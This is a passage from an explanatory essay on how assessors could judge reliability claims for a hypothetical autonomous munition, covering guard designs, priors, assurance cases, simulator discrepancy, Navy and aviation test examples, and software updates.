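As with N-version programming, an assessor can't just multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that B is imperfect instead of the probability that it fails. They conservatively assume that an imperfect guard fails whenever A does, so the pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed property of its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on a given occasion. The pair therefore fails with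 a probability of at most *p*A × *p*B, where *p*A is the probability that A fails and *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect.

The munition's 300 failure-free live trials put its rate of wrongful engagements, including attacks outside the permitted area or time, below about 1%. If the guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the upper bound on armed attacks outside that area or time falls to one in 100,000 decisions. Over the planned campaign, this reduces the expected number of such attacks from as many as 1,000 to at most one.

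That average hides a gamble. Every munition carries the same guard design, so there are 999 chances in 1,000 that the guard never lets an attack through because of a design fault, and one chance in 1,000 that it lets through as many as 1,000. (Worn-out parts and assembly errors would add some failures of their own, which Littlewood and Rushby leave out for simplicity.)

An assessor will also be unsure of both numbers. Littlewood and Rushby cite a result for this, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95% sure of the 1% limit and 90% sure that at most one such guard design in 1,000 is imperfect, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% sure of the limit of one in 100,000.

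Some faults could defeat both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, *C*, for the probability of these faults, and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for a well-designed system. This value follows British nuclear practice, under which assessors may not claim a lower one. With this *C*, the munition's limit doubles to two in 100,000. In war, *C* could be far larger. If jamming misled both the munition and its guard on one decision in 1,000, the limit would be just over one in 1,000, however good the proof.

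The connection between the channels can fail too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The system had rated one of its two fuel computers as the healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The munition's main computer should therefore be unable to overrule the guard.

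A guard can also disable the warhead when it shouldn't. In a munition, such a false alarm usually produces a dud, which the buyer can tolerate, so the design suits weapons fairly well. In some aircraft systems a false alarm is dangerous, so the guard would need a much stronger claim of perfection.

But the guard does not protect a civilian vehicle inside the permitted area and time. If a family drives a van through the valley during the permitted forty minutes, even a perfect guard will let the munition attack it. The limit on wrongful engagements there is still 1%, 10,000 times the manufacturer's claim.

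### Test scores for the recogniser

"Perfect" has a clear meaning for a program that disables the warhead outside a set of coordinates, because the program either does this or it doesn't, but not for a second guard on the recognition software. That guard would depend on how well a pattern in the sensor readings matches a real tank, which varies from one scene to the next. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about aircraft monitors and conclude that engineers have to describe such a match by its reliability.

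One of their examples shows how a sensible rule can fail when conditions change. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a succession of stalls. An onboard monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that the equipment carrying the data had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as designed. Patriot made a similar error when it classified the British Tornado as a missile.

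People had written both of those rules down, so investigators could find them afterwards. A learned recogniser has no such list, and its developer usually knows it makes mistakes because it made some on the test images. Suppose the munition's recogniser wrongly picked out 20 of 10,000 harmless vehicles in its test set. The probability that it is fault-free is then zero, so an assessor cannot use the most favourable version of conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a belief in perfection. An error rate of 0.2% is also 2,000 times the claimed limit. The manufacturer would have to explain what stops those errors from becoming attacks.

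The same score can help support a more modest claim. Twenty errors in 10,000 test images give a 95% upper limit of about 0.29% on the error rate. If the assessor is 90% sure that the munition's failure probability in real use is at most 0.3%, 107 failure-free live trials are enough for 95% confidence that it is at most 1%. Without that prior confidence, it would take 299. The assessor would need evidence that the test images resemble what the munition will encounter to justify being 90% sure.

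To check that, the assessor would look for near-copies of the training images in the test set, find out who labelled the images, and compare the harmless vehicles with those in the area of the campaign. The assessor would also need to count errors on harmless objects separately. On a test set of 9,000 tanks and 1,000 harmless vehicles, a weapon could be 99% accurate and still attack 10% of the harmless vehicles, if all 100 of its errors were attacks on them.

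Robustness checks repeat the test with altered images, such as darker, dustier or partly hidden ones. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.2% to 4% in low sun, and low sun makes up a tenth of the operational profile. The overall rate is then about 0.6%, so the assessor can no longer defend a figure of 0.3%. If the error rate doesn't rise, the result shows robustness only to the alterations tested. Testing 10,000 vehicles with five versions of each image also doesn't provide 50,000 independent trials.

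### The developer's process and earlier products

The National Research Council finds the link between process and software quality too weak to count as evidence that a particular program is dependable, although it accepts that better processes can help. Manufacturers often argue that a good process makes good software, but even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed programs. Process records can still show that the delivered munitions contain the same software that the testers tested.

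Littlewood and Rushby are more hopeful about the strictest aviation processes. They argue that these processes are best understood as gathering evidence of possible perfection, and that the record of aircraft software supports them. The two views are compatible if the process includes deep analysis of a fairly simple program, but neither view supports a high prior for a learned recogniser.

Following a standard does not supply a number either. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets levels, each with a target failure rate. According to Bishop and colleagues, it gives no guidance on how confident to be that a system built to a given level achieves its target rate. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, have come across assessors who reason that there is a 90% chance that software built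 to the strictest level fails, on average, at most once in 10,000 demands. They mention this as an example but decline to endorse it.

The results of a development process are better evidence than its paperwork. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) calculates what an assessor can learn from a developer's earlier products if none has failed. In a simplified example, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least nine in ten of the developer's products are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99 in 100 are. The table shows how much of the 5% doubt remains in the worst case.

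| Earlier products | Failure-free demands on each | Failure rate of an imperfect product | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.96% |
| 50 | 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.29% |

In the second row, longer use of the same ten products adds nothing because a developer who makes a perfect product 90% of the time would still make all ten perfect 35% of the time. Adding more products helps much more, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that many developers have 50 similar ones. When an imperfect product fails only once in a million demands, 10,000 demands on each product provide almost no evidence of whether it is perfect. The method can't guarantee any gain if the assessor can state only one of the two starting beliefs.

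The earlier products must also be similar to the new one, and the manufacturer must not have presented only the successful ones as evidence. Zhao and colleagues find similarity most convincing when one team has built a line of products with the same methods, under similar budgets and deadlines. A maker of boundary guards might meet that description. If a maker's earlier weapons followed a laser spot that a soldier pointed at the target, their record would be weak evidence about software that chooses targets itself. An assessor should ask for a list of everything the company has made, including cancelled projects, and ask how the company learned about failures.

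If the same guard unit is already used in many different weapons, an assessor can treat each weapon as a separate case and so has more evidence. But that evidence gives the chance that the guard is imperfect in a typical weapon, and the guard might be perfect in most weapons but faulty in this one. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that an assessor cannot put the result straight into Littlewood and Rushby's product.

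Littlewood and colleagues show that treating an older system's record as a cautious prior for its successor can also give too optimistic a result, even if the successor is certain to be more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old munition was equally likely to have a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in ten. After 300 failure-free trials, an assessor who used the same prior for its successor would practically rule out one in ten and expect a failure rate of about one in 10,000. But if the improvement only reduced the bad case from one in ten to one in 100, a munition that bad would have a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. The bad case would then be harder for the test to detect, and the expected failure rate after the trials would be nearly six in 10,000.

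### Expert judgement

Someone has to turn this evidence into a probability. An expert is well calibrated if claims they make with 90% confidence turn out to be true about nine times in ten. Checking this requires many past claims with stated probabilities and known outcomes.

According to Bishop and colleagues, extensive tests after the Sizewell B reactor was licensed supported, with high confidence, the limit of one failure in 1,000 demands that regulators had accepted. The experts' caution about the stricter original target did no harm, but one success is too little evidence to judge their calibration, and it was never clear how confident they had been. Bishop and colleagues also believe that experts who judge software by the quality of its development often underestimate their uncertainty.

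Checking an expert's forecasts follows the same arithmetic as checking a weapon. It takes 59 forecasts without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that an expert's "95% sure" forecasts are wrong no more than 5% of the time, and 2,995 to show that "99.9% sure" forecasts are wrong no more than 0.1% of the time. The forecasts must also concern questions whose answers can be checked. Checking whether a munition's failure rate is below one in a million would take the millions of trials that the expert's opinion was supposed to replace.

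A buyer can still test experts on easier questions. Before a live trial, each expert could write down the probability that the munition will strike any of 50 parked tractors. An expert who forecasts badly should not supply a prior, but even one who forecasts fairly common errors well may not be able to forecast very rare ones.

Intuition is also an unreliable guide to how pieces of evidence combine. When trials may be correlated, more failure-free operation can lower the confidence an assessor should have, and Zhao and colleagues found other cases where this happens. They therefore warn against relying on engineering judgement without a calculation.

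### Arguments that expose their gaps

An assurance case is a structured argument for a claim about a system, broken down into smaller claims that rest on evidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims should logically imply the larger one wherever possible. If the munition's designers argue that it is safe because they have dealt with jamming, bad light and decoys, they also need to claim, with evidence, that nothing else could cause a wrongful engagement. If they lack that evidence, they should record the gap in the case.

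The method also requires a search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. Some undercut the evidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers validated the test-scoring program against an earlier version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. Other defeaters are direct evidence against a claim, such as the 20 harmless vehicles that the recogniser picked out. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a complete case for the opposite conclusion, because people who argue for a system tend to see what supports it.

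A careful team could probably complete such an argument for the boundary guard. For the recogniser, the argument would depend on the claim that the training and test images cover everything the munition will meet. No proof can establish that claim, and an enemy will try to make it false.

An assurance case doesn't produce the prior. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby argue in a later paper that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most advanced AI models. It describes the method as among the most developed for quantifying confidence, but more likely to help compare cases than to give an absolute probability for the main claim. It also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0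 as a way of gaining confidence. The munition's assessor would still have to choose a number, but would have a written list of the doubts that number has to cover.

### Who sets the prior

Whoever chooses the prior may also decide the outcome, since changing it by one percentage point can determine whether the munition needs any more trials. The manufacturer knows the munition best but gains from a high figure. The programme office is under pressure to deliver weapons on time. An independent assessor has less reason to favour a high figure, but knows less about the design and may overlook good evidence.

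British nuclear regulators require an independent check. Bishop and colleagues quote principles under which a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, the design and the production process, and someone independent also assesses the test programme. The National Research Council wants reviewing a case to cost at most a tenth as much as building it, so that outsiders can afford the review. For weapons, the outsiders would need security clearances and access to the training data, which manufacturers may resist.

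The parties don't have to agree on everything, and they can calculate which disagreements are worth resolving. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a nuclear operator and its regulator hold different beliefs about a developer with 50 failure-free products. If the two start with between 5% and 10% doubt that at least nine in ten of the developer's products are perfect, and also differ on three other beliefs, their final doubts range from 0.05% to 0.12%. If the starting doubts range up to 50%, the highest final doubt is 1.1%.

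It seems most defensible for the manufacturer to write the case and an independent assessor to set the prior, with no influence from the programme office. The assessor should record the prior before seeing the live results. Otherwise the 300 clean trials may influence the prior and then be counted again in the calculation. On the evidence described here, the assessor could defend a high prior probability that the boundary guard is perfect, and a fairly high one that the recogniser fails less than once in 100 decisions under familiar conditions. Nothing on the manufacturer's list would justify 90% confidence in a rate of no more than one wrongful engagement per million.

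## What simulated trials add to the calculation

The manufacturer of the hypothetical munition still has its 10 million simulated trials without a wrongful engagement, more than three times as many as the rule of three requires for its claim. These trials would be enough to support the claim if the simulated munition failed in every scene where the real one would. The assessor therefore has to work out how often the simulated munition passes a scene in which the real one would fail.

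### The gap between the simulator and the real munition

Imagine that the simulator could copy every engagement decision the munition makes in real use. Whenever the real munition attacks wrongly, its simulated copy either does the same or behaves correctly. The first case can't be more common than simulated failures in general, which have probability *s*. The second case, in which the real munition fails but the simulator shows success, has a probability *d*, called the simulator discrepancy. Adding the two gives

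*p* ≤ *s* + *d*.

Ten million failure-free runs put the 95% limit on *s* at about three in 10 million, provided the runs are independent and follow the operational profile. They provide no evidence about *d*, because nobody flew the real munition through those scenes.

Evidence about *d* has to come from paired live and simulated trials. After each live trial, engineers rebuild the same scene in the simulator, with the same vehicles, light and flight path, and check whether the simulated munition behaves as the real one did. If the manufacturer does this for all 300 live trials and never finds a real failure that the simulation did not reproduce, the 95% limit on *d* is about 1%.

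The chances that each limit is wrong add up, so together they must stay within the permitted 5%. Allowing 2.5% for each raises the multiplier in the rule of three from 3 to about 3.7. The limit on *s* becomes 3.7 in 10 million and the limit on *d* becomes 1.22%, for a total of about 1.2%. The 300 live trials alone gave a limit of 1%, so adding 10 million simulated trials has made the result slightly worse.

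Splitting the 5% differently can bring the total back to about 1%, but no lower. Every discrepancy is also a real failure, so a live record with no failures contains no discrepancies. The same 300 trials therefore limit *d* and *p* equally, as would any larger number of pairs, and *s* can only add to the total.

| Pairs without a discrepancy | Limit per million decisions, pairs plus 10 million simulated runs | Limit per million decisions, live trials alone |
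|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12,200 | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 1,230 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 123 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With the even split, supporting a failure rate of one in a million would take about 5.8 million pairs. Because each pair includes a live trial, an army that could run that many would not need the simulator.

### Reasons to trust a simulator

The result would change if the assessor had good grounds, before any pairs were run, for believing that the simulator rarely misses a failure. For the claim of one in a million, the assessor would have to be about 97.5% sure that *d* is at most six in 10 million. The 300 clean pairs would be strong evidence against a *d* of 1%, but in the worst case, where the alternative is a *d* just over six in 10 million, they would multiply the odds on the belief by only 1.0002. Nearly all the confidence would then have to come from somewhere else. Engineers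 might be able to justify that much confidence for the small guard that disables the warhead outside a boundary, since the simulator has to reproduce little more than positions and times. This would be harder for the recogniser, because the simulator would have to reproduce, almost without fail, details such as how a tractor under a tarpaulin looks to a particular sensor at dusk.

Failures of earlier software versions could provide some of the missing evidence. If the simulator reproduces a share *c* of the real munition's failures, *p* is at most *s*/*c*, and a *c* of about 37% would be enough to support the claim. If an early version attacked wrongly in ten live trials, and the simulated munition running that same version also attacked wrongly in all ten twins, then at 97.5% confidence *c* would be at least 69%, and *p* at most 5.3 in 10 million.

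Ten reproduced failures would thus appear to be stronger evidence than 300 clean pairs, but they may be poor evidence about the faults that remain. Engineers have since repaired those ten faults, along with any others that the simulator exposed, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones it can't reproduce, and *c* could be close to zero for them. The check is still worth making, because there would be little reason to trust a simulator that could not reproduce the old failures.

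### Making rare failures common

Most simulated runs are uneventful, so testers often simulate difficult scenes more frequently than they occur in real use. If every scene that could cause a failure appears at least *k* times as often as in real use, the chance of a failure on each run is at least *ks*. After *N* failure-free runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*N* for *ks*, and therefore 3/(*kN*) for *s*, so the *N* runs count as *kN* ordinary runs. With *k* at 1,000, about 3,000 failure-free runs would put *s* below one in a million.

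*k* has an upper limit because the probabilities of all the scenes in the test must add up to 1. Scenes that make up 1% of real use can appear at most 100 times as often in the test. To oversample every possible failure by a factor of 1,000, testers would have to know that all of them occur in scenes that make up at most 0.1% of real use, which is hard to know when the munition has never failed.

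Simulated runs can't reveal failures in a region the testers miss, however many runs they make. If they concentrate on decoys, dust and half-hidden vehicles, and leave out harvesters in low sun, the hypothetical munition could attack every such harvester and still pass every run. As with live trials, testers have to raise the limit on *s* by the share of real use they left out.

When failures occur, testers can correct for the oversampling by weighting each failure, a method called importance sampling. A crash in a scene that appears 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this method to driverless cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated traffic to behave normally most of the time but, at selected moments, to have one vehicle make a dangerous move with a learned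 probability. They removed the uneventful moments, over 99% of the total, from the training data because the simulated traffic could learn nothing from them.

Each test covered 400 metres of a simulated two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million tests, and estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests. In the hostile traffic, it crashed about once every 310 tests. After weighting, about 2,100 times fewer tests (91,000) gave the same precision. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

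Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Using a real car avoided some of the simulator's errors, but because the other vehicles were virtual, the tests probably show little about how well the car recognises real ones.

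These speed-ups come from tests in which the car crashed. Precision of 30% takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic, and crashes also let the researchers check their method. One version of the training gave a weighted estimate of the crash rate that was too low, even though it seemed to be improving because it produced more and more crashes. Feng and colleagues found the error by comparing that estimate with one from ordinary traffic. The invented munition has no failures in its ordinary runs, so its manufacturer could not make that comparison. Feng and colleagues also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles' movements, leaving weather for later work.

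*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the approach as evidence that learning programs can actively expose failures, but notes that reinforcement learning often works poorly when rewards are sparse. The paper proposes using maps of risk around the car to guide the program more frequently.

Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The search looked for near collisions, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulator models the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots, and has too many parts to control one by one. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search program therefore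 chooses the starting numbers for the simulator's random events, and its reward depends on how probable each step is.

An engineer can repair a fault found this way, but the search doesn't give a failure rate. Many less likely failures could together be more probable than the most likely one, and a search may find nothing because it was done poorly. The ACAS X developers estimated the probability of a near collision separately, from sets of simulated encounters. They also flew the system, but *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that test flights through scripted encounters supply engineering data and are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation.

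In September 2018 RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to the existing collision-avoidance system, so an industry with strict safety targets will rely heavily on simulation. But converging aircraft are easier to simulate than farmland, because ACAS X works mostly with positions and speeds.

None of this reduces *d*, so cutting the limit on *s* from three in 10 million to three in 10 billion would leave the invented munition's total at about 1%. Testers could also oversample difficult scenes in the live trials. If they knew that every possible failure lay within 1% of the operational profile and drew all 300 live trials from that part, the trials would be equivalent to 30,000 drawn from the whole profile and would support a limit of one in 10,000. To support a limit of one in a million with the same number of trials, they would have to know that every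 possible failure lay within one ten-thousandth of the profile and draw all the trials from there.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Researchers who test robots also have few real trials and plenty of simulated ones. Several of them have adopted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which starts with the average result of many simulated trials. It then adds a correction, the average difference between real and simulated results in a small set of trials run both on the real robot and in simulation. If the simulator scores a robot ten points too high on average, the correction subtracts those ten points.

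More simulated runs make the simulated average more precise, but the precision of the correction depends on the number of pairs and how much the differences vary between pairs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them down in the right place. Each attempt earned a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a good grasp. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Without the simulator, the same precision would have taken about a third more real trials.

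For a second control program, they increased the simulated trials to 50,000. The interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000, because extra simulated trials could not make the correction more precise. That would have required more pairs or a better simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same method to evaluate delicate robot handling, with 3D reconstructions of real scenes as the simulated twins.

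A related technique, control variates, scales the correction according to how strongly real and simulated results correlate. *Sim2Val* (2025) used it to estimate how close a car came to other vehicles and how far it strayed from the middle of its lane. In one case, 138 real samples with matching simulations gave the same precision as 807 real samples alone.

| Task | Real samples with simulated twins | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real samples saved |
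|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, first program (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, second program, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Robot arm, second program, three easier positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car's distance from others at intersections (*Sim2Val*) | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |

The large saving in the last row depends on an unusually accurate simulator and a measurement that varies in every scene. Badithela and colleagues also warn that the usual control-variate interval has no guarantee with small samples. In some of their checks against a known average, the interval missed the true value more often as they added simulated trials.

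### When no trial fails

Of these cases, the easier starting positions in the robot experiment are the most like the munition. The robot succeeded more often from those positions, but the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained, so simulated trials no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

With no failures at all, the real and simulated results are identical in all 300 pairs, so the correction is always zero and the correlation is undefined because nothing varies. A control-variate formula that estimates its uncertainty from the spread of the data would then give a failure rate of exactly zero with no margin of error, which is absurd because 300 successes can't prove that a system never fails.

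A valid method has to allow for a munition that fails in just under 1% of real decisions, but only in scenes where the simulator shows success. Such a munition would pass 300 live trials slightly more than 5% of the time, and its simulated copy would pass all 10 million runs. A method that used this record to set an upper limit on the failure rate well below 1% would therefore be wrong about that munition more than 5% of the time. So without some assumption about the simulator, no method of combining these trials can reduce the number of live trials needed.

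The methods remain useful when results vary from trial to trial. They could help the buyer estimate how often the munition hits the tank it aims at, or how closely ordinary tractors match its target profile. The *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says that measuring a quantity instead of recording pass or fail can cut the number of trials by at least half. But a precise average score for tractors does not show how often a rare one will look like a tank.

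### What live tests found on the Navy's test ship

In a documented US Navy case, live tests found problems that simulation could not have found. Navy warships carry radars, missiles and guns to stop anti-ship cruise missiles, sometimes at ranges too short to test with a crew aboard. The Navy therefore installed real combat systems on a remotely controlled vessel, the Self-Defense Test Ship, and used them to fire at incoming targets.

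According to DOT&E's 2014 report, simulations were useful but "have not been able to reproduce the results of many of these tests". DOT&E added that without the test ship, testers would not have found critical problems in how the combat systems of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships defended against certain threats. The Navy had since corrected many of these problems. In this passage, DOT&E was arguing for spending money on such tests, so it had a reason to stress the ship's value, and it didn't say exactly what each simulation had predicted. Still, this is an official finding about several classes of ship, and it concerns the kind of error that *d* measures.

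Live tests are expensive and dangerous, so the Navy still relies on simulation. Its strategy, as DOT&E described it in 2022, is to validate a simulation with a limited number of live tests, then use it to estimate the ships' chance of defeating a missile raid "with statistical confidence". Army officials testing missile interceptions told Breaking Defense (2020) that they too relied on detailed simulations, which they ran hundreds of thousands of times, and used live shots mainly to confirm or correct them.

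Such checks can be weak when live shots are few. Thomas and Dickinson (2015), in *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach*, describe how testers struggled to compare a handful of live results with hundreds from the Navy's simulation. If a simulation predicted 90% success and eight of ten live shots succeeded (invented numbers), the result would fit both the prediction and a true rate of 60%.

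In its report for 2019, DOT&E wrote that live tests of the Zumwalt class of destroyers, using a remotely controlled ship, had also revealed severe problems, and that the Navy had paused the programme to look for their cause. Engineers were already using an unfinished simulation of the ship's defences during development, but the report does not establish that it had missed those problems. In May 2025, according to DOT&E, the Navy's testers completed simulated runs that extended the live results to more scenarios.

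A missile-defence test in December 2010 may be another example of simulator discrepancy. The interceptor's kill vehicle picked out the right object in space but, DOT&E reports, failed to hit it. A review board blamed a guidance fault related to conditions in outer space, according to Defense Daily's *Outer Space Environment Causes MDA Flight Test Failure, Board Finds*. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for such systems, wrote that nobody could have tested for or predicted the flaw on the ground. That would make it a clear example, but the group had an interest in calling the failure unforeseeable.

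The test ship is ageing. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that the Navy had no clear plan for replacing the ship's functions, including supplying the live data used to validate the Navy's simulations.

### What the Pentagon requires before it accepts a simulation

American rules are more detailed on simulators than on the reliability of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires verification, validation and accreditation of simulations that replace live data in operational tests. Broadly, verification checks that engineers built the model they intended, and validation compares the model with the real world. Accreditation is the official decision that the model is good enough for a stated purpose. For operational tests, the testing agency makes that decision, not the manufacturer.

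The agency must state in writing at the start how much uncertainty it will accept. Testers must then collect live data under conditions that match the simulated ones and cover as much of the intended use as possible. They must also justify the number of live trials with a calculation. They may not validate a simulation with the data they used to build, adjust or train it. If the manufacturer of the invented munition tuned its simulated tractors until they matched the 300 live trials, testers could no longer use those trials to show that the simulator is accurate.

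The manufacturer would need far more than 300 pairs to have a good chance of revealing a *d* of 0.1% or less. With 300 pairs, the chance would be about 95% if *d* were 1%, 26% if it were 0.1%, and 0.03% if it were one in a million.

Where live data are missing, the manual allows alternatives such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, or extrapolation from physical laws. Testers must discuss the limits of the results, and the lack of live data may rule out accreditation for those conditions. The manual also distinguishes random error, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic error, which doesn't. For the munition, the 10 million runs reduce the random error in *s* but not the systematic error, *d*.

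A simulator must be accredited before the runs whose results will count, unless DOT&E grants a waiver to a programme it oversees. The manufacturer might therefore have to repeat all 10 million runs, though this would be inexpensive. The rule also makes it harder for anyone to accredit a simulator just because they like its results.

The manual does not set a maximum discrepancy, so an agency could comply while accepting a simulator with an uncertainty of 1%, as long as it had judged that acceptable for the purpose. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) gives more guidance on designing the comparisons, and stresses that decisions based on simulation depend greatly on what information testers gathered and how they analysed it. For a claim of one in a million, an assessor should ask what limit on *d* the accreditation supports, because accredited status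 alone does not establish one.

### Finding faults and disproving claims

Simulators are much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Engineers can use them to stage scenes that are too dangerous to try on the road or too rare to wait for, and can repeat a scene until they understand it. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, three vehicles closed in on the car from different sides, which testers on a public road might never have seen.

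Even a mediocre simulator can help testers choose which real trials to run. IDA (2016), a research institute that advises the Pentagon, describes a torpedo simulator that could not fully reproduce ocean conditions. Testers could still use it to vary dozens of factors, find which mattered most, and plan their expensive in-water shots around those factors and the riskiest conditions. The manufacturer of the hypothetical munition could likewise look for harmless vehicles that its simulated recogniser nearly classified as tanks, then park similar ones on the test range.

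Disproving the claim could take very few live trials, although supporting it takes about three million. Suppose that the 10 million simulated runs, drawn from the operational profile, had produced 30 wrongful engagements. Some might be simulator errors, so testers would recreate all 30 scenes on the range. If the real munition also attacked wrongly in 20 of them, the 95% lower limit on its failure probability would be about 1.3 in a million, which is high enough to disprove the claim.

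## What remains of a failure-free record after an update or retraining

Repairing a fault in the hypothetical munition replaces the software that the trials tested. If the manufacturer retrains the recogniser on new images of harvesters in low sun and installs the result in every munition, the 300 live trials and 10 million simulated ones will have tested a version that is no longer in use.

Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero after an update or retraining. Ladkin and Littlewood treat a program as a fixed rule that gives one output for each input, and its failure probability as the proportion of future inputs the rule will get wrong. An update replaces that rule with another, which may be wrong on different inputs. Under this arithmetic, the new version's failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1 until it has trials of its own.

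Discarding the whole failure-free record seems too harsh after a small update. But an assessor who wants to keep part of it has to show how much the old and new versions have in common.

### Carrying the record over

Imagine both versions facing the same engagement decision. If the new one attacks wrongly, either the old one would have made the same wrongful attack or the two decide differently. The first case is no more common than the old version's wrongful attacks, which have probability *p*old. The second is no more common than disagreements between the versions, which have probability *v*. So

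*p*new ≤ *p*old + *v*.

The simulator discrepancy entered the earlier calculation in the same way, but *v* is much easier to measure because neither version has to fly. Testers can feed recordings from real flights to both versions on a workbench and compare their decisions. If they replay 100,000 situations that represent real use and find no difference, the rule of three puts *v* below about 3 in 100,000. This bound is 30 times the manufacturer's claimed limit and would allow three wrongful engagements in the planned campaign even if the old version had been perfect.

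Supporting a failure probability limit of one in a million this way takes far more testing. If the assessor splits both the limit and the permitted 5% of doubt equally between the old version failing and the new version behaving differently, the old version needs about 7.4 million failure-free trials, and the new version needs about 7.4 million replays without a difference.

Replay preserves a modest limit on failure probability much better than a strict one. The old version's live trials put its failure probability below 0.99%. After 100,000 replays with no difference between the two versions, the limit for the new version is only slightly higher, at about 1.01% with the same overall confidence.

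Some differences between the versions are improvements, such as when the new version holds fire on a tractor that the old one would have struck. Reviewers can leave these out and count only the situations in which the new version attacks wrongly and the old one would not have. They need to know what each recorded object actually was, and they should not work for the team that made the update.

A set of recordings also becomes weaker evidence when a developer reuses it to choose among versions. Suppose the developer tries 20 candidates on the same 100,000 situations and releases one that shows no difference from the old version. If each candidate's true rate of difference is 3 in 100,000, and the candidates differ independently of each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. The final comparison therefore needs recordings that the developer has not seen. Testers should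 also compare each new version with the one that produced the failure-free record. If they compare it only with its immediate predecessor, the limits on the rate of difference add up, reaching 30 in 100,000 after ten updates.

### Where a replay stops being valid

A recording contains only what the old version's sensor captured. Suppose the old version flew past a farmyard, but the new one, given the same images, turns back for a second pass. Its camera would then view the yard from another angle, perhaps with the sun low behind a harvester. The recording has no images from that second pass, so it cannot show whether the new version would have attacked.

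The inequality still holds if testers count every differing command as a difference, including a turn or a change of zoom. Two versions that issue identical commands receive identical images, so neither can attack wrongly unless the other does too. But a retrained recogniser will rarely reproduce every command. Its match scores shift a little on most images, the flight path moves by a metre, and *v* approaches 1, making the limit useless.

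Testers could ignore small deviations from the recorded flight path, but that assumes that a difference of a metre never matters. They could also simulate the views missing from the recording, but then the calculation must again account for the discrepancy between simulation and reality. Some of the evidence has to come from flights that the new version steers itself, which it can make without a warhead.

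A replay can also miss changes in timing. A larger recogniser might reach the right answer 0.2 seconds later, too late for the munition to pull out of a dive. This delay would not show up on a fast office computer, so testers should run the replay on the munition's own processor.

### Old cases that a retrained recogniser gets wrong

When a programmer changes the line of code that checks a boundary, reviewers can often trace which decisions depend on it. But retraining an object recogniser can change millions of numbers at once, and may make it worse at recognising objects that the retraining wasn't meant to affect. Machine-learning engineers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

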